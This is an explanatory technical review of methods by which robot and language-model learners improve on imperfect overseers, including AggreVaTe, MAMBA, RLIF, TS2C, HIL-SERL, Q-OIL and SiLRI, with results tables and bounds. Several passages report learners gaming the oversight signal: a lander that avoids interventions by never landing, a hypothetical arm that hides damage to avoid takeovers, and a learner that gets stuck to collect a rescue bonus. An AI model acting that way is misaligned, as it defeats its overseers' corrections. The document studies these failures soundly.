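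A simplified version of LOLS did worse than plain reinforcement learning on the three walking and hopping tasks. It relied on a neural network that Cheng and colleagues had trained on the overseer's runs to estimate the overseer's values. The estimates were accurate in the states the overseer had visited but poor in those the learner reached. Behaviour cloning has the same problem when it predicts the overseer's actions. On two simpler tasks, where the estimates transferred better to the learner's states, the same method surpassed the overseer.

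Chang, Brantley and colleagues (2023) apply the same separation to language models in *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM*. Their algorithm, D²LOLS, begins with a version of AggreVaTe in which the learner starts a text and the overseer finishes it. After a set number of rounds, it switches to reinforcement learning in which the learner finishes every text, though the overseer starts some of them. They prove that the final learner is at least as good as the overseer and locally optimal, without assuming that the gap is small. The proof covers update rules more cautious than PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm they used in practice.

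The overseer in these experiments was the supervised model from which the learner started, so it was no more capable than the learner at the start. One task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, scored from 0 to 1 by a sentiment classifier. The starting model averaged 0.55, D²LOLS 0.97, LOLS 0.93 and the AggreVaTe version 0.95, but PPO alone also reached 0.97. On a second task, writing a sentence that contains given words, the differences between D²LOLS and PPO were about the size of the variation between repeated runs. Nearly all of the improvement over the overseer therefore came from the reward, which PPO also used.

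The limit of one-step improvement is clearer in a summarisation task, though each method was run only once. Another language model compared each summary with one that people had preferred. It chose the starting model's summary 44.3% of the time, the AggreVaTe version's 49.0%, and PPO's 54.3%. AggreVaTe, which has the overseer finish the texts, improved on the overseer, but by less than PPO, which lets the learner finish them.

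### Several imperfect overseers

A learner with more than one overseer can combine their strengths. Suppose a task has two stages, and both must succeed. Overseer A passes the first stage with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.4, so it completes the task with probability 0.36. Overseer B passes them with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8, so it completes the task with probability 0.40.

One rule is to follow whichever overseer has the higher value in the current state. The learner then follows B at both stages, because B's value is 0.40 against A's 0.36 at the start and 0.8 against 0.4 at the second stage. The result is 0.40, and the learner never uses A's skill at the first stage.

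The learner can instead look one step ahead and assume that the best available overseer continues from there. After the first stage, the best value is B's 0.8, so acting like A now is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and acting like B is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. The learner should act like A first and then like B. Even a learner that already succeeds 60% of the time can learn from these two overseers, although both are much worse than it is at the whole task.

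If each stage is a single action, B's values alone would be enough here, because AggreVaTe could try A's action and let B finish. Values from both overseers are necessary when the better finisher depends on the state, for example if A were better than B at the second stage in rain.

Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020) prove in *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* that both rules do at least as well as every overseer from any starting state. The proof compares the learner with the highest of the overseers' values in each state. If the learner takes the action of the overseer with the highest value, the highest value in the next state is at least as great as that overseer's value there, so on average the learner loses nothing at any step. They give an example in which looking ahead does worse than the other rule, but they prefer it because it can improve on even a single overseer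 and doesn't require the learner to see the overseers' actions.

The MAMBA algorithm estimates each overseer's value in a state, meaning the total reward that overseer can be expected to earn from there. In each round it picks an overseer and a switching time at random, lets the learner start the task and the overseer finish it, and uses the rewards to train a network that predicts that overseer's value in any state. The learner then performs the whole task, and MAMBA evaluates its actions against the highest of the predicted values. A setting, λ, determines how far the learner's own rewards count before a prediction replaces the rest. At λ = 0 the method makes one-step improvements like AggreVaTe's, and at λ = 1 it is ordinary reinforcement learning.

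Cheng and colleagues tested MAMBA on four simulated control tasks with up to eight partly trained overseers. Some were very weak. On the pole-balancing task CartPole, the overseers' scores ranged from 9 to 87. A learner trained with only the best CartPole overseer clearly surpassed it at λ = 0 but fell short of the optimum, and did better at λ = 0.9. With λ = 0.9, MAMBA learned faster than both plain reinforcement learning and a version of AggreVaTe on all four tasks. Adding overseers strictly weaker than the first could speed up learning further, although the benefit shrank on the more complex tasks, where the learner had more values to estimate from the same number of runs. Since λ = 0.9 is close to ordinary reinforcement learning, the overseers probably sped up learning more than they improved final performance.

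MAMBA runs a bad overseer as often as a good one. MAPS, which Liu, Yoneda and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Active Policy Improvement from Multiple Black-box Oracles*, runs the overseer with the highest plausible value in the current state, which is its estimated value plus a bonus for uncertainty. The paper's bounds on the number of runs needed to identify the best of K overseers in a state are up to about K times lower for MAPS than for random choice. In tests with three overseers per task, MAPS outperformed MAMBA, plain reinforcement learning and the best overseer on three of four tasks. The exception was a walking task, where Liu and colleagues suspect that the value estimates were inaccurate early in training. A variant, MAPS-SE, also chooses when to hand over to an overseer. It lets the learner continue until it reaches a state where the best overseer's value is uncertain enough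 to justify measuring it.

A later method from the same group, RPI (Robust Policy Improvement), treats the learner as another overseer. The learner learns from its own continuation wherever its estimated value is the highest.

### What these labels cost

All of these methods need a measured reward for the task, and that reward also gives the learner the information it needs to surpass its overseers. In the two-stage task, neither A nor B has to know that A is better at the first stage, because the record of passes and failures shows it. When nobody can score the outcome, as with much advice or long-term planning, completing the task does not produce a label.

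The second drawback is that these methods take more of the overseer's time. In a task of 100 steps, one run can give DAgger 100 labels, but it gives AggreVaTe only one, for one action in one state. Ross and Bagnell suggest training with DAgger first and using AggreVaTe only to refine the result. LOLS tries every action at every decision, so an answer with 40 decisions and three options at each takes 120 completions. In the MAMBA experiments, each round of training on the two harder tasks used 256 runs. A program overseeing a simulator can manage this many, but a person hardly could, and would also have to rescue the car after each random action.

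A fair comparison of two actions often also requires returning to the same state. This is easy in text, where a model can restart from any earlier word, but usually impossible for a car on a road. Without restarts, AggreVaTe has to estimate the difference between the actions from separate runs that reached similar states. Cheng and colleagues calculate that this version needs 1/(1 − γ) times as many rounds as copying actions, where γ is the discount factor, or 100 times as many at the common setting of γ = 0.99.

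If the overseer can predict the outcome, the run doesn't have to be completed. Ross and Bagnell allow predicted outcomes as labels, and point out that even a crude estimate may help, such as that driving off a cliff is very bad. Some of the takeover methods in the next section use value estimates to decide when to intervene. But relying on predictions makes the learner depend on the overseer's judgement again. If the cautious driver believes that overtaking the van is worth 75 when it is worth 88, the learner will stay behind the van, and no measured outcome will correct the error.

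## Taking over control: knowing when and knowing what

An overseer that can take the controls must decide when to step in, which the gating rule determines, and then what to do. It may be good at the first decision and poor at the second, and the two can even come from different sources. In *UniIntervene* (2026), for example, a trained model detects when a robot has stopped making progress, and the correction aims for a target taken from past interventions.

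### A person decides when

DAgger's coin flip works badly when the overseer is a person. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) gives two reasons. If the person's steering takes effect only some of the time, it feels like a lag in the controls, which makes people overcorrect. If the learner steers all the time, the person never sees what their own steering would have done, and they need that feedback to steer well.

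HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) gives the person uninterrupted control for as long as they want it. The learner drives until the person judges that it has left the set of safe states. The person then takes the wheel, steers back to safety and returns control to the learner. Only the person's actions during these recoveries enter the dataset.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road where the car had to weave between stationary vehicles. Every learner started from behaviour cloning on 10,000 labels, and HG-DAgger and DAgger then added about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In trials on a real car with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger learner never collided or left the road. The DAgger learner collided once and left the road once, while the cloned learner collided once and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues consider these counts too small to prove much. In simulation,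 DAgger became less stable in later rounds, when the learner had more control, and they suspect that the person's labels had got worse.

Here the overseer has to both notice danger early enough and drive out of it better than the learner would, but it doesn't need a higher return on the whole route. Kelly and colleagues add that their method is unsuitable wherever a person can't quickly recognise an unsafe situation and react to it.

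HG-DAgger discards the learner's own driving, so it also loses the information in when the overseer took over. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which the learner can go left or right at a junction. Going right is fine, but going left leads to a bad state, where the overseer takes over and demonstrates the way out. A learner that always goes left and copies the way out perfectly has zero training error, because nothing in the dataset marks the left turn as the mistake, yet the overseer has to step in on every run.

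Their own method, EIL, sorts every step by when it happened. The learner's steps well before a takeover count as good enough, because the overseer let them pass, and the last few steps before it count as bad. The learner copies the overseer's own actions, as in HG-DAgger. On a one-tenth-scale car learning a right turn, HG-DAgger needed 223 steps of human control before the car stopped colliding, and EIL needed 311. But the HG-DAgger car kept weaving, because its training data was made up largely of emergency swerves. Its steering scored 0.0217 on a measure of jerkiness, compared with 0.0135 for EIL and 0.0114 for the person.

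### Comparing actions or comparing values

If the overseer is a program, somebody has to write the gating rule down. Xue and colleagues compare two rules in their work on a method called TS2C (Teacher-Student Shared Control):

- **The action rule:** the overseer takes over if the learner gives too little probability to the actions the overseer would choose. More exactly, it takes over if the average logarithm of those probabilities is below a threshold κ.
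- **The value rule:** the overseer takes over if V − Q is greater than ε. V is the value of the state with the overseer driving, and Q is the average value of the learner's actions if the overseer drives on afterwards.

When the car is behind the slow van, the cautious overseer usually stays there, but the bold learner gives almost no probability to doing so. The overseer therefore takes the wheel every time under the action rule. In Xue and colleagues' version of the story, the overseer always follows the van, so the car never gets past. Under the value rule, V is 82 and the learner's overtaking is worth 88, so the difference is −6 and the overseer leaves the learner alone.

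Two theorems describe the mixed driver, meaning the learner and the overseer sharing the car under one of these rules. In both, γ is the discount factor, and β is the rate of intervention, weighted by how much the two policies differ. Theorem 3.3 covers the action rule:

J(overseer) + C ≥ J(mixed) ≥ J(overseer) − C, with C = √2 (1 − β) R_max √(H − κ) / (1 − γ)²

R_max is the highest reward for one step, and H, the entropy, measures how varied the overseer's choices are. (The printed theorem has the overseer's return in the middle as well, evidently by mistake, since the proof bounds the return of the mixed driver.) Theorem 3.4 covers the value rule:

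J(mixed) ≥ J(overseer) − (1 − β) ε / (1 − γ)

The proof of the second result uses the performance difference lemma again, with each action's advantage calculated as if the overseer drove from the next step on. On steps where the overseer acts, the average advantage is zero. On steps where the learner acts, it is at least −ε, because otherwise the overseer would have taken over. With γ = 0.99, the discount weights on the steps add up to 100, so if ε is 0.05, the mixed driver can fall at most 5 points below the overseer.

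Xue and colleagues note that Theorem 3.3 has an upper limit and Theorem 3.4 does not, and conclude that the action rule limits the mixed driver to the overseer's level. The van example is better evidence for this than the theorem, whose upper limit is too loose to show it. With γ = 0.99, the factor √2/(1 − γ)² is about 14,000, while no policy can earn more than 100 times R_max. Unless (1 − β)√(H − κ) is below about 0.007, C is larger than the highest possible return.

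In the earlier sections, values that assumed the overseer would finish could mislead a learner that had to finish alone. The value rule also avoids this problem, because here the overseer can finish. If the learner pulls out and then starts to brake halfway, braking is a new action with a low value, so an overseer that can complete the manoeuvre takes over and does so. This protection is absent once training ends and the overseer leaves, or when the overseer may step in only once. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) studies a chess assistant that can override a player once per game. The gain from that move is Q − V under the player's own policy, because the player has to finish the game.

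To make the learner rely less on the overseer, TS2C subtracts a penalty from the reward for the step before each takeover. In a driving simulator, Xue and colleagues used three overseers with high, medium and low performance, saved at different points of reinforcement learning. The learner's final performance on unseen roads was about the same with all three, so learners with the weaker overseers far outperformed them. With the medium and low overseers, learners trained with an older method that uses a kind of action rule stayed close to their overseer's level. The older method did best on one task, balancing a pendulum, where an action is a single number and the overseer's choice needed only slight adjustment.

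The learner's extra information came from the task reward, which TS2C uses twice. During the first 50,000 steps, the overseer drives with some noise added to its actions, and TS2C uses the rewards to train networks that estimate the overseer's values. The learner then trains on the reward by reinforcement learning. The low overseer was therefore a poor driver with value estimates fitted to the true reward. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail on tasks without a reward signal. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) also relies on a reward, given for completing the task. Its robot copies people in states where their corrections are reliable and elsewhere follows values learned from that reward.

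### Learning from the moment of takeover alone

RLIF (reinforcement learning from intervention feedback) does without the task reward. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, start from a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a crash. Copying the driver would teach the car to brake hard at the last moment, when it should have avoided the situation altogether. RLIF uses the takeover itself as the lesson:

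1. The learner acts while the overseer watches.
2. If the overseer takes over, the step just before the takeover gets a reward of −1. Every other step gets 0.
3. The overseer may drive for a few steps before handing back control.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the learner on all the steps so far, including the overseer's, to collect as few penalties as possible.

In the simulated tests, Luo and colleagues built each overseer from an actor, which chooses the actions after a takeover, and a judge, which supplies the values for the gating rule. If the judge rated the actor's action clearly above the learner's, the overseer took over with a probability of about 95%, and otherwise about 5%. In a second version, the overseer took over at random times.

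The tasks were turning a pen with a robot hand, walking on two legs and hopping on one. The pen score is the percentage of successful attempts. For walking and hopping, a score of 100 matches the return of a reference expert, and some overseers scored higher.

| Task and actor's level | DAgger | HG-DAgger | RLIF, judge picks the moment | RLIF, random moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, about 90% | 78 | 73 | 88 | 43 |
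| Pen, about 40% | 36 | 60 | 81 | 34 |
| Pen, about 10% | 9 | 29 | 64 | 28 |
| Walker, about 110% | 58 | 54 | 109 | 107 |
| Walker, about 70% | 20 | 45 | 100 | 76 |
| Walker, about 20% | 12 | 12 | 103 | 19 |
| Hopper, about 110% | 71 | 80 | 109 | 94 |
| Hopper, about 40% | 39 | 41 | 108 | 104 |
| Hopper, about 15% | 20 | 25 | 108 | 75 |

DAgger's score falls when the actor's level does, as the bounds for copying suggest. RLIF's score falls much less on the pen task and hardly at all on the other two tasks. But RLIF did not win every comparison. With the best walking overseer, a version of HG-DAgger scored 113 when the overseer took over at random and was in control 85% of the time.

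On the pen task, most of RLIF's success depended on the timing of takeovers, since random takeovers more than halved the score at every level. Random timing made much less difference on the hopping task. A learner with a 40% actor and random takeovers still scored 104 there, so the timing can't have been its main source of information. It probably learned more from the recordings that every learner started with, 50 runs each for the pen and the hopper and 10 for the walker, all from expert datasets. Behaviour cloning on these recordings alone scored 54 on the pen, 44 on the walker and 65 on the hopper. In RLIF the recorded steps carry a reward of 0, the highest a step can get, which presumably draws the learner towards them. DAgger and HG-DAgger had the same recordings, so the comparison is fair, but even the learner with a 10% overseer had expert data to learn from.

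Luo and colleagues then had a person oversee a real robot arm and take control with a 3D mouse. The arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, succeeding in all 20 test trials after six rounds, or about 20 minutes. It learned to unfold a cloth in seven rounds, with a success rate of 95%. Nobody had to write a reward function for either task, which would have been especially hard for the cloth. These results show that the timing of a person's interventions can be informative enough to learn from. They are weaker evidence about overseers who are bad at the task, because Luo and colleagues don't report how well the operator could do it alone.

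### Weak actors and weak judges

The theory behind RLIF keeps the actor and the judge apart. Converted to returns, Theorem 6.3 in Luo and colleagues reads:

J(learner) ≥ max{J(actor), J(judge)} − δε/(1 − γ)

J(judge) is the return of the policy whose values the judge uses, δ is the loss of value that the judge tolerates before stepping in, and ε is how often the learner disagrees with the actor or with the judge, whichever is higher. The matching bound for DAgger contains only J(actor). Suppose the actor would earn 40, the judge's policy would earn 90, and the last term is 5. DAgger then guarantees a return of at least 35, and RLIF guarantees at least 85. With RLIF, the overseer no longer has to act well enough to earn 90, but it still has to judge at that level.

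The proof does not fully cover this example. One step requires the learner's return to be within the last term of both policies' returns, which is impossible here because it would have to be within 5 of both 40 and 90. The contradiction comes from assuming that the overseer would never interrupt its own actor. An actor that a good judge would never interrupt is itself a good actor, so the theorem as proved applies only when the actor and judge are about equally able.

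The argument about the judge holds on its own. Suppose the judge steps in whenever the learner's action is more than δ worse than the judge's own choice, and the learner has learned never to provoke a takeover. The learner then loses at most δ per step compared with the judge's policy, by the same reasoning as in TS2C. However, the simulated overseers compared the learner's action with the actor's choice, not the judge's. A good judge paired with a bad actor therefore stops objecting once the learner's action is about as good as the actor's. This means the learners with weak actors did better than this theory can explain.

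Luo and colleagues also tested worse judges on the walking task. They trained judges on data from policies at 10%, 60% and 110% of the reference level, and combined each judge with three actors. They report the middle actor's level as about 70% in the main results but about 40% in the test with worse judges.

| Actor | 10% judge | 60% judge | 110% judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 110% | 79 | 86 | 109 |
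| Middle | 39 | 71 | 100 |
| About 20% | 34 | 67 | 103 |

The last column repeats the walking scores from the main results, so those scores depended on an excellent judge. Replacing the best actor with the worst lowered the score by 6 points with that judge, while replacing the best judge with the worst lowered it by 69 with the worst actor. The two lowest scores, 39 and 34, are no better than the 44 that behaviour cloning reached from the initial recordings. Scores varied widely between repeated runs, especially for the score of 79, but in every row the learner scored lower as the judge got worse.

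A judge can also be accurate and still give the learner too little information. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes a simulated lunar lander whose overseer steps in only if the craft descends too fast near the ground. Every takeover is justified, but the learner trained with RLIF learns to avoid takeovers by staying away from the ground, so it never lands.

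Their analysis covers all the policies that provoke the fewest takeovers. If the overseer steps in at every departure from a single best policy, only that policy is left. If it steps in only to prevent one particular disaster, many policies are left, including useless ones, and nothing in RLIF favors the good ones. Pronovost and colleagues' remedy keeps the learner close to the policy it started with, unless takeovers push it away. This helps if the starting policy already contains useful knowledge of the task, which supplies the information missing from the takeovers. In their tests, the remedy improved the learner across a wide range of overseers.

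### How many false alarms an overseer can afford

An overseer may also step in too often. In the ten-step example, taking over on an unusual step gained 0.3 points on average, and taking over on a routine step lost 0.1. That calculation assumed an overseer who could tell the two kinds of step apart. Suppose instead that it recognises only 80% of the unusual steps and also interrupts a share q of the routine ones. With two unusual steps and eight routine ones, the expected gain is

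2 × 0.8 × 0.3 − 8 × q × 0.1 = 0.48 − 0.8q

The overseer helps as long as q is below 60%. At 60%, it makes 4.8 unnecessary takeovers and 1.6 useful ones per run, a ratio of three to one. The gains and losses then balance, because each unnecessary takeover loses a third of what a useful one gains.

The tolerable rate of false alarms depends heavily on how rare the unusual steps are. In a task with two unusual steps and 98 routine ones, the gain is 0.48 − 9.8q, so the overseer must interrupt fewer than 4.9% of routine steps for the gain to be positive. That limit still allows about 4.8 false alarms per run, but they are now spread over 98 routine steps instead of eight.

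An overseer that recognises bad actions is more useful than one that recognises only difficult situations, as assumed so far. One overseer in the earlier example succeeded on only 40% of unusual steps, compared with the learner's 50%, and lowered the return from 8.6 to 8.4 by taking over on all of them. If the same overseer steps in on those two steps only when the learner is about to fail, it keeps the learner's successes and rescues 40% of its failures, provided that the steps the learner would fail aren't also especially hard for the overseer. The success rate on each unusual step then rises from 50% to 70%, and the return rises to 9.0. An overseer that detects errors perfectly does no harm even if it acts poorly, because it replaces only actions that would have failed anyway.

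This calculation covers only what happens during a takeover, but false alarms also affect what the learner is taught. In RLIF, each false alarm penalizes a harmless action. Spencer and colleagues varied how readily a simulated overseer stepped in and found that an intermediate level worked best. Stepping in too readily kept the learner out of the states it most needed to learn about, while stepping in too rarely gave it too little to learn from.

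### Are mistakes easier to detect than to fix?

Luo and colleagues justify RLIF by saying that for many problems a mistake is easier to detect than to correct optimally. Their robot experiments are consistent with this, but an attempt at either task lasted at most five seconds, and it is easy to see when a peg misses its hole. The claim is much less secure when an error has delayed effects, leaves no visible trace, or happens in a situation the overseer doesn't know.

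Suppose a driver takes a wrong turn and the overseer steps in only at the dead end, many steps later. RLIF puts the penalty on the last step before the takeover, and reinforcement learning carries it back to earlier steps at a discount. With γ = 0.99, an action 69 steps before the penalised one receives about half the penalty. In principle the learner can trace the trouble to the wrong turn, but only after enough runs to show that this turn leads to takeovers and others don't. EIL instead marks a fixed window of steps before the takeover as bad. In the car experiments this window was 15 steps, or about three metres of driving, so a wrong turn before that would count as good enough. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) found that real people tend to step in when progress stalls rather than at the single worst action, which makes the timing even less precise.

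Hidden errors are worse because waiting longer doesn't reveal them. If the robot arm forces the peg into its hole and cracks the inside of the socket, the operator sees a success and doesn't touch the mouse. The effect on the learner depends on how the method treats steps where the overseer doesn't intervene. HG-DAgger discards the step, so the learner at least learns nothing from it. EIL labels it good enough. RLIF gives it a reward of 0, the highest possible, so training will encourage forcing the peg if that makes takeovers less likely. The methods that learn the most from when the overseer intervenes are therefore the most vulnerable to errors the overseer can't see. Kelly and colleagues assume the favourable case, in which the person sees the full state and the learner has only limited sensors.

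An overseer may misjudge unfamiliar situations in both directions. If the cautious driver has never overtaken anything, a clean overtaking manoeuvre can look like the start of an accident, and a real mistake can look harmless. Spencer and colleagues saw the effect of unreliable judgement in a racing game where the overseer was a neural network that often gave very different scores to similar-looking images. EIL and HG-DAgger both learned quickly at first and then stopped improving.

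A partial answer is to detect unfamiliarity instead of error. Kelly and colleagues used a learner made up of several neural networks and measured its doubt by how much their outputs differed. They recorded this doubt each time the person took over and set an alarm threshold from the later takeovers. In simulation, the trained car had about 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started from states below the threshold and 7.5 when it started from states above it. The timing of the person's takeovers had helped to identify where the learner was unreliable, and the person could still drive in those places.

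TS2C has a similar alarm, but it is based on the overseer's uncertainty. Ten networks estimate the overseer's value function, and the overseer takes over if their estimates for the learner's action differ widely. The overseer therefore takes control where it is least able to predict the consequences, which is safe only if its driving is more reliable there than its value estimates.

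## How good human corrections are and what they cost

The overseers in many of these experiments were programs, so researchers could choose how well they acted and judged, but a person's abilities have to be measured. Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks, including picking up and placing an object. All eight were familiar with controlling robots remotely. They watched two camera views on a screen and steered with a SpaceMouse, a desktop knob that moves in three dimensions. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 steps, and people were in control for roughly 40,000 of them.

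### When people step in, and how well they steer

To grade the actions, Teegavarapu and colleagues first trained a reference policy for each task by reinforcement learning, rewarding only success. Its networks estimate V for each state and Q for each action, assuming the reference policy chooses every later action.

By these estimates, the robot's last action before a takeover was about as good as its actions at other times, but V had already stopped rising or begun to fall before that action. People were responding to a lack of progress more than to any single bad action. The protocol may explain part of this result, since it had participants intervene when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress.

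Teegavarapu and colleagues used the finding to build a rule that predicts an intervention when V has fallen by more than 0.158 over the last nine steps. On held-out recordings, the rule caught 61% of human interventions, but only 17.5% of its alarms were correct. A rule based on the value of the latest action caught 45%, with 11% of its alarms correct. Random guessing at the rate people intervened scored 8% on both measures. Stalled progress is the best of these predictors, but it leaves most of the timing unexplained.

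The corrections were often poor. If the only reward comes at the end of a task, a lower Q usually means more steps to the goal, so Teegavarapu and colleagues converted each Q into a number of steps. They scored each action by dividing the number of steps remaining after it by the number remaining after the best action. The reference policy scores 1 by definition, and higher scores are worse. People averaged 1.91 in demonstrations and 3.16 in interventions. In 83% of the intervention segments, the robot approached the goal more slowly than the reference policy would have, and in 30% it moved further away. The person's action had a higher Q than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. If people were no better than the robot at these moments, the figure would be about 50%.

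All of these figures depend on the reference policy. A low Q can mean a slow action or a risky one. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, the best action 20 steps from the goal has a Q of about 0.82. A score of 3.16 in that state corresponds to a Q of 0.53, which could mean 43 lost steps, or no lost steps and a 35% risk that the reference policy would then fail to finish the task. Someone who grasps an object from the left, when the reference policy has only learned to grasp from the right, may get a low Q for a movement they would have completed well. Teegavarapu and colleagues suspect differences of this kind, because the robots they finally trained succeeded about as often as the people (70–80%) but tended to choose other actions. The networks may also be inaccurate in states the reference policy rarely reaches, which is where people tend to take over.

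The comparison between interventions and demonstrations is safer because both are measured the same way, and every participant's interventions were worse than their demonstrations. One likely reason is that taking over halfway through a movement is itself difficult. In *ROVE* (2026), operators steer a humanoid robot with their own body and hands. Even skilled operators often start a takeover by pulling the hand back, continuing the failing movement, or spending time adapting to the robot's posture.

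### Learning from corrections without copying them

HIL-SERL, the system that trained the robot in the eight-person study, lets the learner depart from the corrections it receives. The system, described in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), keeps two stores of data, one for 20 to 30 demonstrations and one for the steps taken during training. In systems of this kind, the operator's corrections usually go into both. Each training batch draws equally from the two stores, and a classifier gives a reward only when the camera images show a completed task. Reinforcement learning then estimates how good each action was, whether the human or the robot chose it.

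After 1 to 2.5 hours of training per task, the robots could assemble a computer motherboard, fit a timing belt and whip a block out of a Jenga tower, with success rates close to 100%. On average, they succeeded about twice as often as imitation methods trained on the same amount of human data, and finished 1.8 times as fast. Luo, Xu and colleagues say the robots were also faster than people on almost all the tasks. Beyond the human data, the robots learned from the classifier's reward and their own attempts, so the operator only had to bring the arm into situations where it could succeed.

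HIL-SERL's formula for training its policy contains no term for imitation, although *ROVE* lists it among the methods that assume optimal corrections. Its weakness is that it underuses some of the person's corrections early in training, when its value estimates are too inaccurate to show that a correction was useful.

Teegavarapu and colleagues' own method, Q-OIL, adds a small bonus to the reward for every step on which a person was in control. This encourages the learner to try what the person did, while the task reward still decides whether it was a good idea. The bonus requires two value estimates, or critics, each trained towards its own target:

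- **Task critic:** task reward + γ × the task critic's value for the next step
- **Optimistic critic:** task reward + bonus + γ × the task critic's value for the next step

The learner follows the optimistic critic. With only one critic, the bonus would also raise the value of whatever led to the takeover. In the main experiments, the bonus was 0.025 per step and completing the task earned 1. A 20-step rescue would earn nearly half as much as a success, so the learner would have a reason to get stuck. With two critics, the bonus raises the value of each corrected step but not of the mistake before it. In a test on a small grid, a learner with one critic got stuck, while a learner with two found the goal.

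The bonus matters less as takeovers become rarer, because fewer sampled steps include it. Q-OIL also copies corrections directly, with a fixed weight of 0.1, and the effect of this copying does not fade in the same way.

Four people then supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, for 48 runs. Q-OIL reached the highest success rates and needed the fewest interventions. HG-DAgger, which copies the corrections, learned the tasks only partly. HIL-SERL and RLIF, which penalises the step before a takeover, did not learn the tasks within the limit of 8,000 or 12,000 steps. That limit explains much of the result, since HIL-SERL did well in its original tests with more time.

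On a real arm, Q-OIL's success rates were 10–50% higher than the other methods', and it required almost 30% less human effort. One person supervised all of these runs, so the results may partly reflect that person's habits. Teegavarapu and colleagues also used Q-OIL to improve a pretrained model that controls two arms. It put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 attempts, while the same training without the bonus never succeeded. The person took over 17 times during Q-OIL's training and 36 times during the training without the bonus.

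A simulated test varied the skill of the corrector. HG-DAgger performed about as well as Q-OIL when the corrector was perfect. Q-OIL's lead was largest with the weakest correctors, which completed the three tasks only 42%, 44% and 58% of the time. Q-OIL's results also got worse with poorer correctors, but less than those of the other methods.

### Deciding which corrections to trust

Q-OIL gives the same bonus to a good correction and a bad one. SiLRI, the method in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, assumes that people are reliable in states where they act consistently. For example, operators hanging a decorative knot on a hook all pick up the knot in much the same way, but their movements vary widely when they try to get it over the hook.

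SiLRI fits a bell curve to the human actions for each kind of state. The centre is the typical human action, and the width shows how much people vary. A narrow curve leaves the learner little room to deviate, and a wide one leaves it more. A weight, λ, rises in states where the learner deviates too far and falls where it stays within the limit. The learner then minimises

[−Q + λ × (squared distance from the typical human action)] / (λ + 1)

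In one task, the average λ rose above 1 early in training and later settled around 0.3. Imitation and estimated value have equal weights when λ is 1, and imitation has 23% of the weight when λ is 0.3.

However, consistency is an imperfect sign of quality. Operators who share a bad habit produce a narrow curve around the wrong action, and SiLRI then keeps the learner close to that action. When there are two good ways to grasp an object, the curve is wide, and its centre may be a movement that nobody would make.

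The method was tested on eight tasks with real robots. It reached 90% success in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed, which saved 18 minutes. The table gives success rates over 15 trials for four of the tasks, first under normal conditions and then when someone moved the object during the attempt.

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a bin | 93%, then 7% | 93%, then 33% | 100%, then 93% |
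| Push a T-shaped block | 53%, then 27% | 27%, then 20% | 67%, then 47% |
| Hang the knot | 53%, then 27% | 0%, then 0% | 100%, then 53% |
| Pick up a spoon | 87%, then 27% | 47%, then 27% | 87%, then 80% |

HG-DAgger was ahead for the first ten minutes of training, then got worse on some tasks as poor corrections accumulated. HIL-SERL had a harder problem than in its original tests, because the robot could move objects up to 30 centimetres in each direction and rotate freely. When SiLRI trained on the bin task without copying the operator, it performed about as well but took about 13 minutes longer to get there, so on that task the operator's actions sped up learning while the reward determined how good the robot became.

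Operator skill affected SiLRI less than HG-DAgger. On the T-shaped block, a skilled operator needed 99 steps per success and an unskilled one needed 125. Each method had one training run with each operator. SiLRI averaged about 74% success and HG-DAgger 63%, and HG-DAgger's two runs differed much more than SiLRI's. Two runs per method are too few to say how much skill matters.

*ROVE* divides each takeover into an adaptation phase, in which the operator is still getting oriented, and a recovery phase, which begins once the task is clearly progressing again. It subtracts one point for every step and 500 for a failed attempt. It also subtracts 500 at the end of the adaptation phase, so the value estimates treat everything up to that point as leading to failure and the recovery as a new start.

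Since the recovery phase still contains good and bad movements, ROVE estimates values optimistically. Suppose similar states led half the time to a total of −100 and half the time to −500. An ordinary estimate would be the average, −300. ROVE gives more weight to outcomes above its current estimate than to those below it, so with weights of nine to one, its estimate would be −140. The method then labels the 30% of movements with the highest advantage as good and trains the robot on all the movements and their labels. In use, the labels steer the robot towards good movements.

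Over three rounds of data collection, the robot's success rate rose from 45% to 80% at wiping a whiteboard and from 57% to 87% at putting bread into a toaster. The HG-DAgger version did worse on both tasks than the robot had done before any corrections, and it often hesitated, as its operators had. The position of the 500-point penalty may also matter. With other settings equal, success on the whiteboard was 65% when the penalty came after the adaptation phase and 50% when it came at the start of the takeover, a difference of only three successes in 20 trials.

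These methods tolerate operators who act poorly because the learner gets a separate signal of whether it succeeded, but a person often has to help provide that signal. In the SiLRI experiments, the success classifier could be 95% precise before training and still make many mistakes once the robot began to explore, and the operator corrected its output with a foot pedal. The person therefore needs to recognise a completed task more than to act well. This is easy with a knot on a hook but harder when the result has hidden faults.

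### What a human overseer costs

With the original DAgger, a person may have to steer while their steering has no effect on the car. Kelly and colleagues compare the related problem of shared control to what happens to pilots, who tend to push harder when they notice that their controls have less effect. These overcorrections can make an aircraft oscillate. People may also change how they steer over time, so the learner copies a style they would not normally use.

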